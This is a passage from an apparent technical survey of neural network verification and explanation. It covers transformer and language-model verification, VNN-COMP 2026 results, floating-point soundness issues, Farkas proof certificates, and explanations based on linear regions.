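The researchers built this step into a verifier, Vertex-CROWN, and tested it on small image classifiers that split each picture into patches and use the patches as tokens. The table shows the share of images for which each method proved robustness. The digit models consist mainly of attention. The "full block" models add a residual connection and a feed-forward layer. For the full block models, the last column uses the better of the two methods' bounds for each wrong label.

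| Model | Largest change per pixel | CROWN | With exact softmax bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Digits 0 and 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), full block | 0.01 | 45.6% | 48.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, full block | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10 in gray, full block | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

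The rates for digits count only images that the model classifies correctly. The other rates count all images. Without any attack, the Fashion-MNIST model classifies 70.8% of images correctly and the CIFAR-10 model 34.6%.

On selected small attention blocks, Vertex-CROWN took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per problem, compared with 1.5 to 3.7 seconds for α-CROWN. In one setting it proved 62.5% of the properties, while branch and bound with a limit of 600 seconds per problem proved 50%. α-CROWN did better on a block with a residual connection.

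These improvements are large but start from a low base. Tjeng and colleagues could settle almost every robustness question about ReLU digit classifiers for changes of 0.1 per pixel, although the comparison is rough because the models were trained differently. The models in *Vertex-Softmax* also have only one block and no layer normalization.

### The vision transformer benchmark

A VNN-COMP benchmark proposed by the α,β-CROWN team contains two slightly deeper vision transformers, which have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and classify CIFAR-10 photographs. One has two layers and cuts each image into 4 patches, while the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. Both have three attention heads, and they classify about 60% and 62% of unaltered images correctly. The designers replaced layer normalization with batch normalization, which is linear after training.

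Each of the 200 properties allows every pixel to change by 1 of its 255 brightness steps, and the time limit is 100 seconds. The designers removed images for which a strong attack had found a counterexample, as well as those that a CROWN-like method could easily prove. These are the 2026 results:

| Verifier | Reported as proved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
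| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

ACT, from the University of New South Wales, came tenth in the competition overall but reported a proof for every property on this benchmark, often in about a second. The benchmark cannot confirm this result because it contains no known counterexamples. A program that always answered "proved" would also score 200, and Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. On other benchmarks, ACT received ten penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. The 123 proofs by α,β-CROWN are therefore a safer measure of what verifiers can do.

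### From small transformers to language models

A language model with 30 billion parameters is about 400,000 times as large as the biggest network in this benchmark, so memory alone is an obstacle. The standard programs for interval bounds, CROWN and α-CROWN keep all the weights and the coefficients of the bounds on a single graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two techniques for training large models to spread these matrices over several processors, which provides more memory but doesn't make the bounds tighter.

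Two works from September 2026 apply verification methods to language models, and both use zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points c + Gβ, where c is a center, G is a matrix and every entry of β lies between −1 and 1. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes how the verifier CORA passes a zonotope through a network. CORA computes the effect of linear layers exactly. It replaces a smooth activation with a line plus an error interval, which could be 0.268z + 0.439 ± 0.473 for h2 in the running example. The method is sound but incomplete.

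*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to show that a finding about one input to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, also holds for all nearby inputs. Attention scores are quadratic and each token's vector has 768 entries, so writing out one score in full would take 768², or about 590,000, terms. The program avoids storing these terms by computing bounds directly from the quadratic expression, which takes about one second per sample. In GPT-2's first layer, these bounds were the tightest of those tested. CROWN did better than interval arithmetic on small models but worse on GPT-2.

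To reach the second layer, the program encloses everything the first layer computes and the layer normalization that follows. For each perturbation size, the test covered 480 attention queries (5 samples, 12 heads and 8 positions). A similar test on the larger GPT-2 medium covered 384. The certificates concern attention in only the first two of GPT-2's twelve layers, so they do not guarantee anything about the words the model produces.

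### Making the model easier to verify

Engineers can replace the smooth parts of a transformer with piecewise-linear ones, such as sparsemax in place of softmax. For two tokens with scores s₁ and s₂, sparsemax gives the first a weight of (1 + s₁ − s₂)/2, cut off at 0 and 1. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) computes the smallest adversarial change to a transformer's input exactly, but Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi point out that the result holds for sparsemax, not standard softmax. The method also has to handle quadratic constraints, because attention still multiplies queries by keys. An existing model would need retraining after the replacement, and a proof about the new model would not apply to the original.

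A proof for a ReLU network sometimes carries over to a GELU network. GELU is never above ReLU and never more than 0.17 below it. Changing ReLU to GELU in the running example can therefore lower h1 by at most 0.17, and any change to h2 can only raise f. The ReLU network's minimum on the box was 0.7, so the GELU network's minimum is at least 0.53. In a deep network, though, these errors pass through many layers of weights and soon become too large for the bound to be useful.

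Some networks without linear pieces can also be verified exactly. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) studies networks whose outputs are polynomials. The line from an input to the nearest point on the decision boundary must be perpendicular to the boundary. This condition and the equation of the boundary form a system of polynomial equations. A program finds all the solutions and keeps the real solution nearest to the input.

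Suppose the boundary is x1² − x2² = 0 and the input is (1, 2). The system has two solutions, (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The first is nearer to the input, so the robustness radius is about 0.71 in straight-line distance. The number of solutions can grow exponentially for larger networks. Alexandr and colleagues also tested simplified self-attention modules with cubic boundaries and found fewer solutions than for a typical cubic.

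### Verifying a small classifier on top of a language model

Another option is to verify only a small network that takes the language model's output as input. The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP does this for two tasks, recognizing when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot and recognizing medical questions. Sentence-BERT, a language model, turns each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. A classifier with 30 inputs and 128 ReLU neurons then uses the embedding to label the sentence.

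To build a property, the designers produce variants of a sentence with the same meaning by changing characters and words and asking another language model for paraphrases. They compute the embeddings of all the variants and draw the smallest box that contains them. The property holds if the classifier gives every point in the box the positive label.

Because the classifier is a small ReLU network, the problem is easy for modern tools. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 1,080 properties within the limit of 20 seconds per property. They proved 418 and found counterexamples to the other 662, even though the designers had trained the classifiers to resist attacks within such boxes.

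A counterexample here is a point in the box that may not be the embedding of any real sentence. A proof covers only the box, and a new paraphrase can have an embedding outside it. A verified classifier could still serve as a filter in front of a chatbot, but the proof would not cover the chatbot's answers.

### Settling for probabilistic guarantees

The verifiers NNV and n2v can also use conformal prediction, a statistical method that only requires running the model. In its simplest form, the program draws random inputs from the permitted set and records how close each one comes to breaking the property. After 999 draws, the chance that the next random input comes closer than all of them is at most 1 in 1,000. This guarantee holds for transformers as well as ReLU networks, and the method scales to larger models than exact or linear bounds do.

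The guarantee depends on the next input coming from the same random source. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately and may find one that random sampling would almost never produce.

Most guarantees for large language models have limits of this kind. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi list several, including statistical guarantees over a distribution of prompts and programs that check an AI agent's actions against explicit rules while it runs. Another example is Erase-and-Check, a wrapper that protects a model against adversarial prompts of limited size. None of these methods proves how the transformer itself behaves in the worst case.

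## Checking a verifier's answer

A counterexample is easy to check. Anyone can confirm that the input is permitted, run the network on it once and see whether the output is forbidden. There is no similarly quick check when a verifier reports that no counterexample exists. The user could repeat the search with a second verifier, but that may take just as long, and the second verifier may also have errors.

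Better tools cannot remove this difference entirely. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so whenever one exists, there is short evidence for it. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) points out that if there were always equally short evidence when none exists, NP would equal coNP, which is a major open problem. Proofs that a property holds can therefore be very long.

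### Exact regions and rounded arithmetic

A network's regions and local linear maps are exact only in real-number arithmetic. Computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation. In single precision, a common format, neighboring numbers between 2 and 4 are about 0.00000024 apart.

Suppose the permitted inputs of the running example have x1 between −0.375 and 2.375, and x2 between 0.625 + 2⁻²⁴ and 3.375, where 2⁻²⁴ is about 0.00000006. The lowest value of f is at the corner (2.375, 0.625 + 2⁻²⁴), where both neurons are on:

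f = −x1 + 3x2 + 0.5 = 3 × 2⁻²⁴.

This is above zero, so every permitted input gets the positive label. In single precision, however, x1 + x2 rounds to 3 at this corner and x1 − x2 rounds to 1.75. The program computes f = 3 − 3.5 + 0.5 = 0, so the label is negative. A program that evaluates −x1 + 3x2 + 0.5 directly gets 2⁻²², so the label is positive. Two correct implementations of the same network can therefore give different labels near a boundary.

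Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit this. They tested MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, on networks that classify handwritten digits and small color photographs. They darkened 64 test images until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness, then searched the verified boxes for images that the running network would mislabel. They tried five ways of computing the network's convolutional layers in PyTorch, a software library, for a total of 320 cases.

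The researchers found a mislabeled image in 82 of the cases. Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm that had the largest rounding errors, failed in 32 of its 64 cases. These rates do not apply to ordinary images, because the researchers deliberately chose properties that were barely true, but an attacker can choose inputs in the same way.

CROWN's looser bounds kept it from falsely certifying the darkened digit images. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original images but for none of the darkened ones. However, it failed when the attacker could also design the network. Jia and Rinard built a small network that CROWN certified as robust, and found adversarial examples for all five implementations. Their construction relies on a common shortcut, in which a verifier merges neurons that are always on with the next layer. Merging changes the rounding, as in the example above. This attack would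 matter to a company that relies on a verifier's approval when accepting networks from outsiders.

Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger box than necessary, for instance 0.1 per pixel for a claim about 0.09999, guarantees nothing, partly because an attacker can scale a network's scores to magnify rounding errors. A sound verifier has to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and also allow for rounding in the network's own computation. Its result may then hold only for certain implementations, and switching to Winograd convolution or lower-precision hardware can invalidate it. Another option is to restrict weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large enough, the network can round away all numerical error.

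### Deciding what counts as a counterexample

Rounding also affects counterexample checks. In earlier years, the VNN-COMP competition accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct.

Suppose the box around (1, 2) in the running example has half-width 1.37498. The lowest value of f is 5.5 − 4 × 1.37498 = 0.00008, so a verifier that proves f > 0 is right. But a check with a tolerance of 0.0001 would accept the corner where f is 0.00008 as a counterexample with f ≤ 0, even though the property is true.

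In 2026 the organizers required the input to satisfy the specification exactly. They ran each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks. If the output also satisfied the specification exactly, they accepted the counterexample, and any tool that had reported a proof lost points. If the output missed the specification by at most 0.0001, they recorded the result as "correct with tolerance". The tool that submitted the input still got full points, but the result did not count against tools that had reported a proof.

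Both tools in the example could therefore still score points, but the disputed corner would no longer count as evidence that the property is false. The rule cannot settle every borderline case, because ONNX Runtime also rounds.

### Wrong and unsupported answers in 2026

The organizers penalized eight of the 13 tools in the regular track:

| Tool | Penalties | Benchmarks with the most penalties |
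|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | safeNLP (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU (14) |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation (2) |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |

These totals count both wrong verdicts and cases where a tool reported a counterexample but supplied none or an invalid one, so they do not show how many false proofs each tool gave. Agate's developer, David Shriver, says a last-minute bug produced invalid counterexample files. On safeNLP, which has 662 false properties, Agate received 661 penalties and had no counterexample accepted.

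A tool with few penalties can still be unsound. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for their extremes and reports a proof if the range it finds excludes a violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". The organizers counted 204 of them as correct proofs and penalized the tool only twice. They usually don't know the true answer, so they can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

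### Benchmarks with known answers

*SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this problem with networks trained to have known counterexamples that standard attacks fail to find. A verifier that claims to prove a property with a known counterexample must be wrong. The benchmark revealed bugs in the verifiers α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed a new version of the benchmark for the 2026 competition, with 60 properties of two image-sized networks. SuperSimple's gradient attack found no counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39, which suggests that their searches are much stronger than a standard attack. NeuralSAT found 13 and received eight penalties.

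For the SAT ReLU benchmark, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of which have a solution, and turned each into a network with a construction inspired by the NP-completeness proof of Katz and colleagues. A second output excludes inputs other than 0 and 1, so a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution. The correct answer for each network is therefore known from its formula. The verifiers α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright each gave the right answer for all 100.

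NeuralSAT got a perfect score on these benchmarks but received penalties on others. Like any test, these benchmarks can expose a bug but cannot show that a verifier has none.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can instead supply evidence for each proof, so that the user doesn't have to trust the verifier. The evidence follows the verifier's search, in which each branch of splits ends at a leaf whose linear program has no solution. The verifier has to show this for every leaf.

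The property with half-width 1.2 needs only one split, on h2. If h2 is on, a counterexample must satisfy

x1 ≤ 11/5
−x2 ≤ −4/5
−x1 + 3x2 ≤ −1/2.

The first two inequalities come from the box, and the third expresses the condition f ≤ 0. Multiplying them by 1, 3 and 1 and adding the results cancels the variables on the left and gives 11/5 − 12/5 − 1/2 = −7/10 on the right. This leaves 0 ≤ −7/10, which is impossible, so the leaf contains no counterexample.

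The multipliers (1, 3, 1) are a Farkas certificate. For a general system Av ≤ b, Gokavarapu defines it as a vector y with

y ≥ 0, yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0.

The Farkas lemma guarantees that such a vector exists whenever the system has no solution. Finding the vector requires solving a linear program, but checking it takes only multiplication and addition. The checker can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors.

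The other leaf, with h2 off, has the inequalities x1 + x2 ≤ −1/2, −x1 ≤ 1/5 and −x2 ≤ −4/5. The multipliers (1, 1, 1) give 0 ≤ −11/10, a contradiction. The proof also needs a lemma that h1 is always on. Adding −x1 ≤ 1/5 and −x2 ≤ −4/5 proves the lemma, since it gives x1 + x2 ≥ 3/5.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* adds such proofs to Marabou, which, like Reluplex, combines simplex with case splits. Simplex works by multiplying and adding equations, so Marabou can obtain the certificates by keeping track of these steps. The checker then does the following:

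1. It confirms that the top of the tree contains the right network and property.
2. At each split, it confirms that the branches cover both states of the neuron.
3. It checks each lemma. Some lemmas use a fixed list of facts about ReLU, such as that a neuron's output is zero if its pre-activation is never positive.
4. It checks the certificate at each leaf.

If rounding has made a certificate invalid, the check fails and the user gets a warning. A slower solver with exact arithmetic can then work on only that leaf.

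The checker may also contain bugs, though it is much simpler than a verifier. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) uses the theorem prover Imandra to prove a version of the Farkas lemma that its checker relies on, and converts Marabou's certificates to fit that version.

Even a perfect checker confirms a result only for real arithmetic. In the rounding example, the same multipliers (1, 3, 1) give the contradiction 0 ≤ −3 × 2⁻²⁴, so the certificate is valid. The single-precision program still gives the corner the negative label.

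### The cost of producing proofs

Proofs use a lot of memory. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, ran Marabou on 180 queries about the ACAS Xu networks. Marabou used up 16 gigabytes of memory on 57 of them. Proofs for the queries it finished contained about 302,000 certificates on average.

Many of these certificates support lemmas that the final proof doesn't need. Isac and colleagues therefore work backwards from each leaf and keep only the lemmas it depends on, directly or through other lemmas. They also use the slack in each contradiction to remove more lemmas. Suppose a lemma had tightened the bound on x1 in the first leaf above from 5/2 to 11/5. With the original bound, the sum would be −4/10 instead of −7/10, which is still negative, so the program can delete the lemma.

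The table shows averages before and after this procedure:

| Benchmark | Certificates per proof | Seconds to verify | Seconds to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 266 → 295 | 66 → 8 |
| Control systems (cersyve) | 163,592 → 51,284 | 87 → 93 | 14 → 3 |
| Handwritten digits (CORA) | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,278 → 1,583 | 1,633 → 266 |
| safeNLP | 55,067 → 10,119 | 14.7 → 14.9 | 5.9 → 1.0 |

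On ACAS Xu, memory failures fell from 57 to 11, and the number of properties proved rose from 82 to 104. On one query, Marabou still either ran out of memory or produced a proof that failed the check, depending on the settings. The researchers suspect numerical instability.

The "before" times already include proof production, so the table doesn't show how much slower Marabou is than a verifier that produces no proofs. Scale is also a limitation. The digit network has only 1,750 ReLU neurons, and the researchers used only competition benchmarks that proof-producing Marabou could reasonably handle. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), which reports work in progress, proposes a way to make proofs more compact. One part of the proof would show that a simplified network has the property, and the other that the simplified network covers everything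 the original can do. VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs, but Ladner and colleagues name them as a long-term goal.

### Questions to ask about a verification claim

- Which network did the verifier analyze? It may differ from the one in use if engineers later merged layers or reduced the precision of the weights.
- Which arithmetic does the result cover? A proof in real arithmetic does not rule out errors from rounding, and a proof for one floating-point implementation may not apply to another.
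- Which inputs does it cover? "Robust" may refer to changes in one pixel or in all of them.
- Who or what checked the answer? A certificate that passed an independent checker is stronger evidence than agreement between several verifiers, which in turn is stronger than one verifier's unsupported report.

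## Explaining one prediction from its linear piece

Verification shows whether a network has a given property, but people affected by a prediction often want to know the reason for it, such as why a network rejected their loan application. For a ReLU network, one explanation is the local linear map Ax + c around the input. Each coefficient in A is the exact rate at which the output changes with one input feature, and the region's inequalities define where that rate applies. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, offers the same kind of explanation, but its coefficients apply everywhere.

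### OpenBox

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a method called OpenBox. It covers any activation function made of straight pieces. On each piece a neuron returns rz + t, where r and t are constants (for ReLU, r is 0 or 1 and t is 0). The class probabilities are then

F(x) = softmax(Ŵx + b̂),

where Ŵ and b̂ are the region's A and c. The whole network is therefore equivalent to a finite set of linear classifiers, each with its own region. OpenBox doesn't list them all. It goes through the training examples and stores a classifier whenever an example has a new activation pattern.

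An explanation from OpenBox has two parts. The first is the matrix Ŵ, whose row i contains the weight of each input feature for class i. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the difference between two classes' rows shows how strongly each feature favors one class over the other. The second part is the coefficients of the region's non-redundant inequalities, which explain why the input belongs to that region.

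Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on small grayscale images of clothing. One network distinguished ankle boots from bags, and another distinguished coats from pullovers. Each had 784 inputs, one per pixel, and only 10 hidden neurons. They compared OpenBox with LIME, a popular method that fits a linear model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of an input. LIME was so slow that they used only 600 test images for each task.

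The first test was whether each explanation reproduced the network's own probabilities. OpenBox matched them on every image, as the algebra guarantees. LIME's linear models were slightly off for boots and bags and far off for coats and pullovers, and some of the probabilities they predicted fell outside 0 to 1.

The second test measured consistency. The researchers paired each image with its nearest neighbor and computed the cosine similarity of the two explanations, which is 1 when the weights are proportional. With OpenBox, the similarity was exactly 1 for about half of the images, because they lay in the same region as their neighbors. LIME's similarity was much lower.

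The small size of the networks helped OpenBox. The training images fell in only 78 regions of the first network and 23 of the second. In a version of the coat network with constrained weights, one region contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training images. A network like that is almost a linear classifier, so similar images usually get the same explanation.

### When a small change reverses the reason

The running example shows what can happen near a boundary:

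| Input | f | Coefficient of x1 | Coefficient of x2 | Distance to the region's edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| (1.9, 2) | 4.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.07 |
| (2.1, 2) | 4.4 | −1 | 3 | 0.07 |

Suppose f is a credit score and x1 is the size of the loan a customer requests. A customer who asks for 1.9 learns that a larger loan would raise the score, while an otherwise identical customer who asks for 2.1 learns that a larger loan would lower it. Both explanations are correct because the score peaks at x1 = 2, but neither customer learns about the peak, which is the more useful fact.

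A program can at least warn the user that the edge is close. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, compute the distance to the edge as the smallest value of

|z| / ‖∇z‖

over all neurons, where z is the neuron's pre-activation and ∇z is its gradient with respect to the input. For h2 at (1.9, 2), this is 0.1/√2, or about 0.07.

In trained image networks, the edge of an input's region is usually very close. Lee and colleagues trained an ordinary four-layer network on handwritten digits and found that each of the 10,000 test images lay in a different region. The median distance to the edge was 0.0006. For half of the images, changing one well-chosen pixel by about 0.005, little more than one brightness step, moved the image out of its region. Two similar digits would therefore almost never share an explanation, unlike the clothing images in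 the OpenBox test.

Larger networks tend to have smaller regions. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) measured the distance from 10,000 random inputs to the nearest region boundary and found that it was roughly inversely proportional to the number of neurons. Individual distances varied over many orders of magnitude.

Small regions would matter less if neighboring regions had similar maps. *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the regions around a test point often have similar gradients, but that the similarity falls quickly with depth, until the gradients resemble white noise. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) cites two 2019 studies in which gradient-based explanations changed substantially while the output barely changed. Both studies traced the changes in the explanations to region boundaries.

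### Averaging over regions

One remedy is to average the gradient over many nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does by adding random noise to the input. Suppose the average covers all values of x1 within 0.5 of the input's value, with x2 fixed at 2. At (1.9, 2), 60% of these values lie in the top region and 40% in the right one, so the average coefficient of x1 is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. At (2.1, 2) it is −0.2. The coefficient now changes gradually, and its small size suggests that x1 has no clear effect here. But the average is not the exact coefficient of either region, and it depends on the amount of noise.

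Integrated gradients averages along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the input x. The contribution of input i is

(x_i − x_i′) × (the average of ∂f/∂x_i along the line).

The contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). With (0, 2) as the baseline, x1 contributes 1.9 at both (1.9, 2) and (2.1, 2), so the explanation is stable across the boundary. At (5, 2), which is in the same region as (2.1, 2), x1 contributes −1. The sign differs between these two inputs because the method measures the total effect of raising x1 from 0 to its current value, rather than the effect of raising it a little further, which is negative at both.

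### Merging regions and training for larger ones

Another approach replaces many local maps with a few. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) describes a program called Aletheia, which lists the local linear models that a network uses on its training data. For a network with four layers of 40 neurons, trained on about 7,900 credit records, Aletheia found 7,423 local models, and 98.2% of their regions contained either a single record or only records with the same outcome.

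Aletheia groups nearby regions with similar coefficients, attaches small groups to larger neighbors and fits a new linear model to the data in each group. For the credit records, only one group remained, so a single logistic regression could replace the network. Across 100 repetitions, the merged models had an average test AUC of 0.805, compared with 0.800 for the networks. AUC measures how well a model ranks one class above the other, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. For points arranged in circles, which no single line can separate, merging lowered the AUC from 0.917 to 0.872.

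In a study of home loans, Sudjianto and colleagues merged 62 regions into three, and the AUC on test data rose from 0.832 to 0.839. The three groups roughly matched borrowers of medium, low and high credit quality, and different variables were decisive in each. The task may need fewer than three models, because the largest group's model had an AUC of 0.854 when applied to all the training loans, about the same as the three models together.

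Merged models are easier to read, but because they are new models, they do not explain exactly why the original network made a decision. A bank that wants exact explanations would have to make its decisions with the merged models too.

Sattelberg and colleagues show that merging works much better for some networks than for others. They took image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, grouped the local maps for each of the ten outputs separately, and replaced each map with its group's average. With ten groups per output, an Inception-type network's test accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 96.6%, while a ResNet's fell from 98.9% to 81.7%. The ResNet reached only 93.8% even with 10,000 groups per output.

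Engineers can also train a network to have larger regions. Some do this mainly to defend against adversarial examples, but Lee and colleagues did it to stabilize explanations. They added a penalty for neurons whose pre-activations are close to zero or change quickly with the input. On handwritten digits, the median distance to the edge of the region rose from 0.0006 to 0.0092, while accuracy stayed at 98%. The benefit was much smaller for a ResNet that classified photographs. When they altered the image slightly, the median change in the gradient was only about 6% smaller with the penalty than without it.

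### The offset

Many attribution methods multiply each coefficient by the value of its input and call the product the input's contribution. At (1.9, 2) in the running example, the contributions are 1.9 and 2. They add up to 3.9, but f is 4.4, because the contributions leave out the offset c, which is 0.5.

A ReLU network without biases has no offset. Multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the contributions add up exactly. With biases, the offset can account for the entire output. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, discuss the function

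f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

At x = 0.5 the neuron is on and f = x, so the input contributes 0.5 and the offset is 0. At x = 2 the neuron is off and f = 1, so the input contributes nothing and the offset is 1. Because the offset differs between regions, it can carry information about the input. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) cites an experiment in which the bias term alone sorted photographs into 100 classes with more than 30% accuracy, compared with 1% for guessing.

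The offset also depends on where the scale of an input starts. If x1 were measured from 1 instead of 0, its contribution at (1.9, 2) would fall from 1.9 to 0.9 and the offset would rise to 1.5, although the network's output would be the same. For the same reason, a black pixel with value 0 always has a contribution of zero, even if making it white would change the network's answer.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no method that gives each input a single number can always satisfy two natural requirements: that the numbers stay the same throughout a region, as the coefficients do, and that they account for the whole output. The local map of a network with d inputs and one output has d + 1 constants, and d numbers cannot represent all of them. Integrated gradients meets the second requirement, relative to its baseline, but not the first.

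Their solution is to give contributions to the biases as well:

f(x) = Σ x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + Σ b_j · ∂f/∂b_j.

The second sum equals the offset. This identity is exact, but it produces an extra number for every bias. In image networks each bias acts at particular positions, so the researchers combine the bias terms into a single picture, which they call FullGrad. They do this by taking absolute values and rescaling them, so the numbers no longer add up to the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the full decomposition accounts for f(x) itself, while baseline methods account for a difference between two outputs, so their contributions are not directly comparable.

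Armenta keeps the offset as an extra column in a table with one row per class and one column per input. Each row adds up exactly to the score of its class. Two networks that compute the same function around an input have the same table there, even if their neurons differ. In a network with smooth activations, f(x) − ∇f(x)·x still gives the offset, but the coefficients and the offset generally change whenever the input changes.

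### Answering "why" and "why not"

A person who asks for a reason often has an alternative in mind. In *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) use regions to explain both why a fully connected ReLU network, such as one that controls a vehicle, output one action and why it did not output another.

To answer a "why" question, the program takes the region's inequalities and adds the conditions under which the chosen action has the highest score. It then removes every redundant inequality, which requires solving about one linear program per neuron. At (1, 2) in the running example, the label is positive because x2 ≥ x1 and x2 > −x1. The condition f > 0 follows from these two, so the program leaves it out.

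To answer a "why not" question, the program first looks for an input in the same region that would lead to the other action. If it finds one, it returns the comparison between the two scores. Otherwise it flips the state of one neuron at a time, then two at a time, and so on, until it reaches a region where the other action is possible. It then returns the inequalities that differ between the two regions. In the worst case, the program has to search through 2^n patterns of neuron states for a network with n neurons. Woods and colleagues expect the search to end much sooner in practice, but they report no experiments.

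From (1, 2), the program has to flip h2 to reach a region with negative labels, so its explanation would be that the label is not negative because x1 ≤ x2. This is true but incomplete, because with x2 at 2, raising x1 to 2.1 breaks the condition without changing the label. The label becomes negative only when x1 passes 6.5, and a user who wants to know what would change the decision needs that threshold.

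The answers can also be too long to read. Each inequality may involve every input, and the number of inequalities can grow with the number of neurons. Woods and colleagues suggest listing the region's corners instead, to show each input's range, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Ranges can also mislead, because a point can fit all of them and still lie outside the region. In the top wedge, x1 can have any value and x2 any positive value, but the point (3, 1) is outside the wedge.

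An exact description specifies the function the network computes near an input, but an explanation that a person can use has to be short and refer to things the person recognizes, and it often has to cover inputs outside the region. Simpler weights can help. When Chu and colleagues required the weights of their coat network to be sparse and non-negative, its test accuracy fell only from 86.8% to 86.7%. Pictures of the new weights clearly showed the collar and breast of a coat and the shoulders of a pullover, whereas the original weights looked cluttered.

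The researchers used these pictures to explain mistakes. They write that the network took one pullover for a coat because the pullover's white collar and breast matched the coat weights, while its dark shoulders and sleeves did not match the pullover weights. A person can use this explanation, but the researchers, not OpenBox, wrote it after looking at the weights of 784 pixels.

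## Using regions as the units of mechanistic analysis

A local linear map explains one prediction, and a network may need a different map for nearly every input. Mechanistic interpretability aims more broadly to describe how a network works in terms of parts that a person can understand separately and then combine. Researchers disagree about which parts to use. The main candidates are single neurons, directions (weighted combinations of neurons) and groups of neighboring regions.

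### Neurons and directions

Neurons would be the simplest units of analysis, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and to metal poles. A neuron in the language model GPT-2 Medium responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions. For a neuron to count as polysemantic, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also requires that changing its activation affect what the model does with both concepts.

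Many researchers therefore look for directions in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes this view, the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each concept has a fixed vector, and a layer's activations are the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. A concept can then involve many neurons, each of which can also contribute to other concepts.

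A layer of d neurons has only d perpendicular directions, but a network can represent more than d concepts in it if their directions aren't all perpendicular. Researchers call this superposition. Suppose two neurons represent three concepts as arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. A later neuron measures a concept by taking the dot product of the activations with that concept's arrow. If only the first concept is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU sets the two false readings to zero. If the first two concepts are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each appears at half strength. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts occur together.

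Black and colleagues point out a second problem with directions. If a direction stands for a concept, making the activation vector longer should only make the concept stronger. But when they scaled up a hidden layer's activations for a picture of a cougar, the classifier's output changed to "cheetah". A direction seems to keep its meaning only over some range of lengths. The linear representation hypothesis does not specify that range, but they proposed that region boundaries might.

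### A layer as a max-affine spline operator

Their proposal builds on spline theory. A spline is a function made of simple pieces, and fitting one usually means choosing both the pieces and the places where they meet. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, describe neural networks with a kind of spline that makes the second choice unnecessary, the max-affine spline:

s(x) = max (a_r · x + b_r), taken over r = 1, …, R.

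At each input, the largest of the R affine functions gives the value, so the slopes a_r and offsets b_r also determine the boundaries.

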